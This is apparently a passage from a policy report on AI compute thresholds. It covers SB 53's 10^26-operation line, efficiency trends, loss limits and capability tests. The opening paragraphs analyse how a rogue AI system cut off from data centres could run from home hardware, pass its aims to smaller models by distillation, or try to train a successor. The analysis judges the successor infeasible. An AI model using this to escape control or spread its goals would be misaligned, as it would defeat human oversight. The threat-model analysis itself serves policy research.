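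If the system had 1.5 trillion parameters, its weights would take up 750 GB at 4 bits, too much even for a Mac with 512 GB of memory. At 2.5 bits they would fit, at 469 GB, but the evidence that such strong compression preserves ability on long tasks comes from a single 27-billion-parameter model. On a laptop, the system would have to run from disk. GLM-5.2, with half as many parameters, needs at least 12 days to write 100,000 tokens that way. A full copy could therefore survive on ordinary hardware, since storage is cheap, but it could do very little there. It could work at a more useful pace on a few expensive workstations.

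The system could instead use a small open-weight model, which would run quickly on a gaming card. That model would have different weights, and there would be no particular reason to expect it to share the larger system's aims. The system could give it instructions or train it on text written to pass on those aims. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to pass R1's reasoning to smaller models. At 10 tokens a second, one workstation would take almost 13 years to generate that much text, so the system would do better to prepare it before losing access to data centres.

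Training a model also takes more memory than running it. The usual method keeps about 16 bytes per parameter, for the weights, the latest changes to them and running averages of earlier changes. At that rate, a 32-billion-parameter model needs 512 GB to train, though it can run in 16 GB with its weights stored at 4 bits each. Other methods need less memory because they train only a small set of added weights, and they fit on a home graphics card. They could change how a small model behaves, but would probably not make it much more capable.

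Training a successor at the frontier would be far harder still. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy an RTX 3060 for about 60,000 years at full speed. The same computation would let Qwen4-35B-A3B write 100,000 tokens about 170 billion times, at 6 × 10¹⁴ operations each time. If the computation needed to train a model to that level of ability fell 6-fold a year for three years, the card would still need almost 300 years. Splitting the work among thousands of homes would make it faster, but by a factor much smaller than the number of cards, because the connections between homes are too slow.

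Cutting off data centres would therefore keep such a system from training a stronger successor long after small copies could run without them. The system could still become more capable by downloading better small models that other people had trained. All of this assumes that the system can't rent or break into servers, which depends on security, not model size.

### What happens to a threshold of 10²⁶ operations?

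California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review. A developer must publish a report before deploying such a model, and the strictest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

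The line stays fixed while the training compute needed for a given ability falls. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* points out that the line will miss efficient new models and still include older, less capable ones. The foundation says efficiency doubles every 16 months. The table shows how far the line would have to move to keep covering the same ability at that rate, and at the faster rate from Ho and colleagues.

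| Years from now | Efficiency doubles every 16 months | Efficiency rises 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The last figure is slightly less than the 5.0 × 10²³ operations used to train LLM-jp-4's 8-billion-parameter model. A legislature that lowered the threshold this fast would soon be regulating small research groups, and most of their models would not have the ability in question.

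In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. The LessWrong post cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning. On these numbers, most of the year's Claude models would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if even one of its models had exceeded the threshold, and Nesov notes that "most" allows for the possibility that the Fable and Mythos models did.

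Models that fit on home computers are even further below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a dense 27-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens takes 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventeenth of the threshold. Reinforcement learning adds to this, but it would have to increase the total about 17-fold to reach the threshold.

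Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that efficiency gains could put more capable and riskier models under the threshold, and noted that DeepSeek's latest models at the time already fell below it. The law firm Orrick, by contrast, expected cheaper computing and growing investment to push more models over the threshold (*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Both can happen at once, since companies can spend more on their largest models while making their smaller ones more efficient.

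A draft federal bill that Anthropic reportedly wrote sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he puts the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's statement suggests that this overstates the gap for most Claude models. But Sacks's concern about small companies still holds, because a threshold low enough to cover efficient frontier models will also cover less capable models from other developers.

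### Could laws use measured ability instead?

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions (State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). Under the law, it should favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training begins (California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). A developer can estimate the number of operations in advance but can't know a model's test scores until the model exists, so these criteria favour counting operations, even though ability is closer to what the law is about.

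OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed setting limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Developers would agree not to let loss fall below those limits until they could better understand and monitor their models. Better algorithms lower loss, as does more computation. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. A limit on training operations could miss such an acceleration if it came from better methods.

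Kaplan objects that loss doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Radar Digital notes that the companies measure loss on different text and that the test settings varied, so the second comparison is less reliable. A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

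A limit on pre-training perplexity would be a particularly poor test for home-sized models. Their small size keeps their perplexity high, and many of them get their best skills from distillation and reinforcement learning. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports such limits as one measure among several but warns that developers could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly.

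Anthropic proposes combining measurements of the finished model's abilities, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new AI it does. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers already name abilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. One possible test has novices carry out a simulated version of the key steps with and without the model.

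Such tests would apply as easily to a 27-billion-parameter model as to a trillion-parameter one. But running them is harder than counting operations, and a low score may mean only that the testers failed to bring out the ability. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how, as models approach the top score on existing tests, those tests can no longer show that a dangerous ability is absent. Open-weight models also have to be tested before release, because a regulator that finds a dangerous ability afterwards can't recall downloaded copies.
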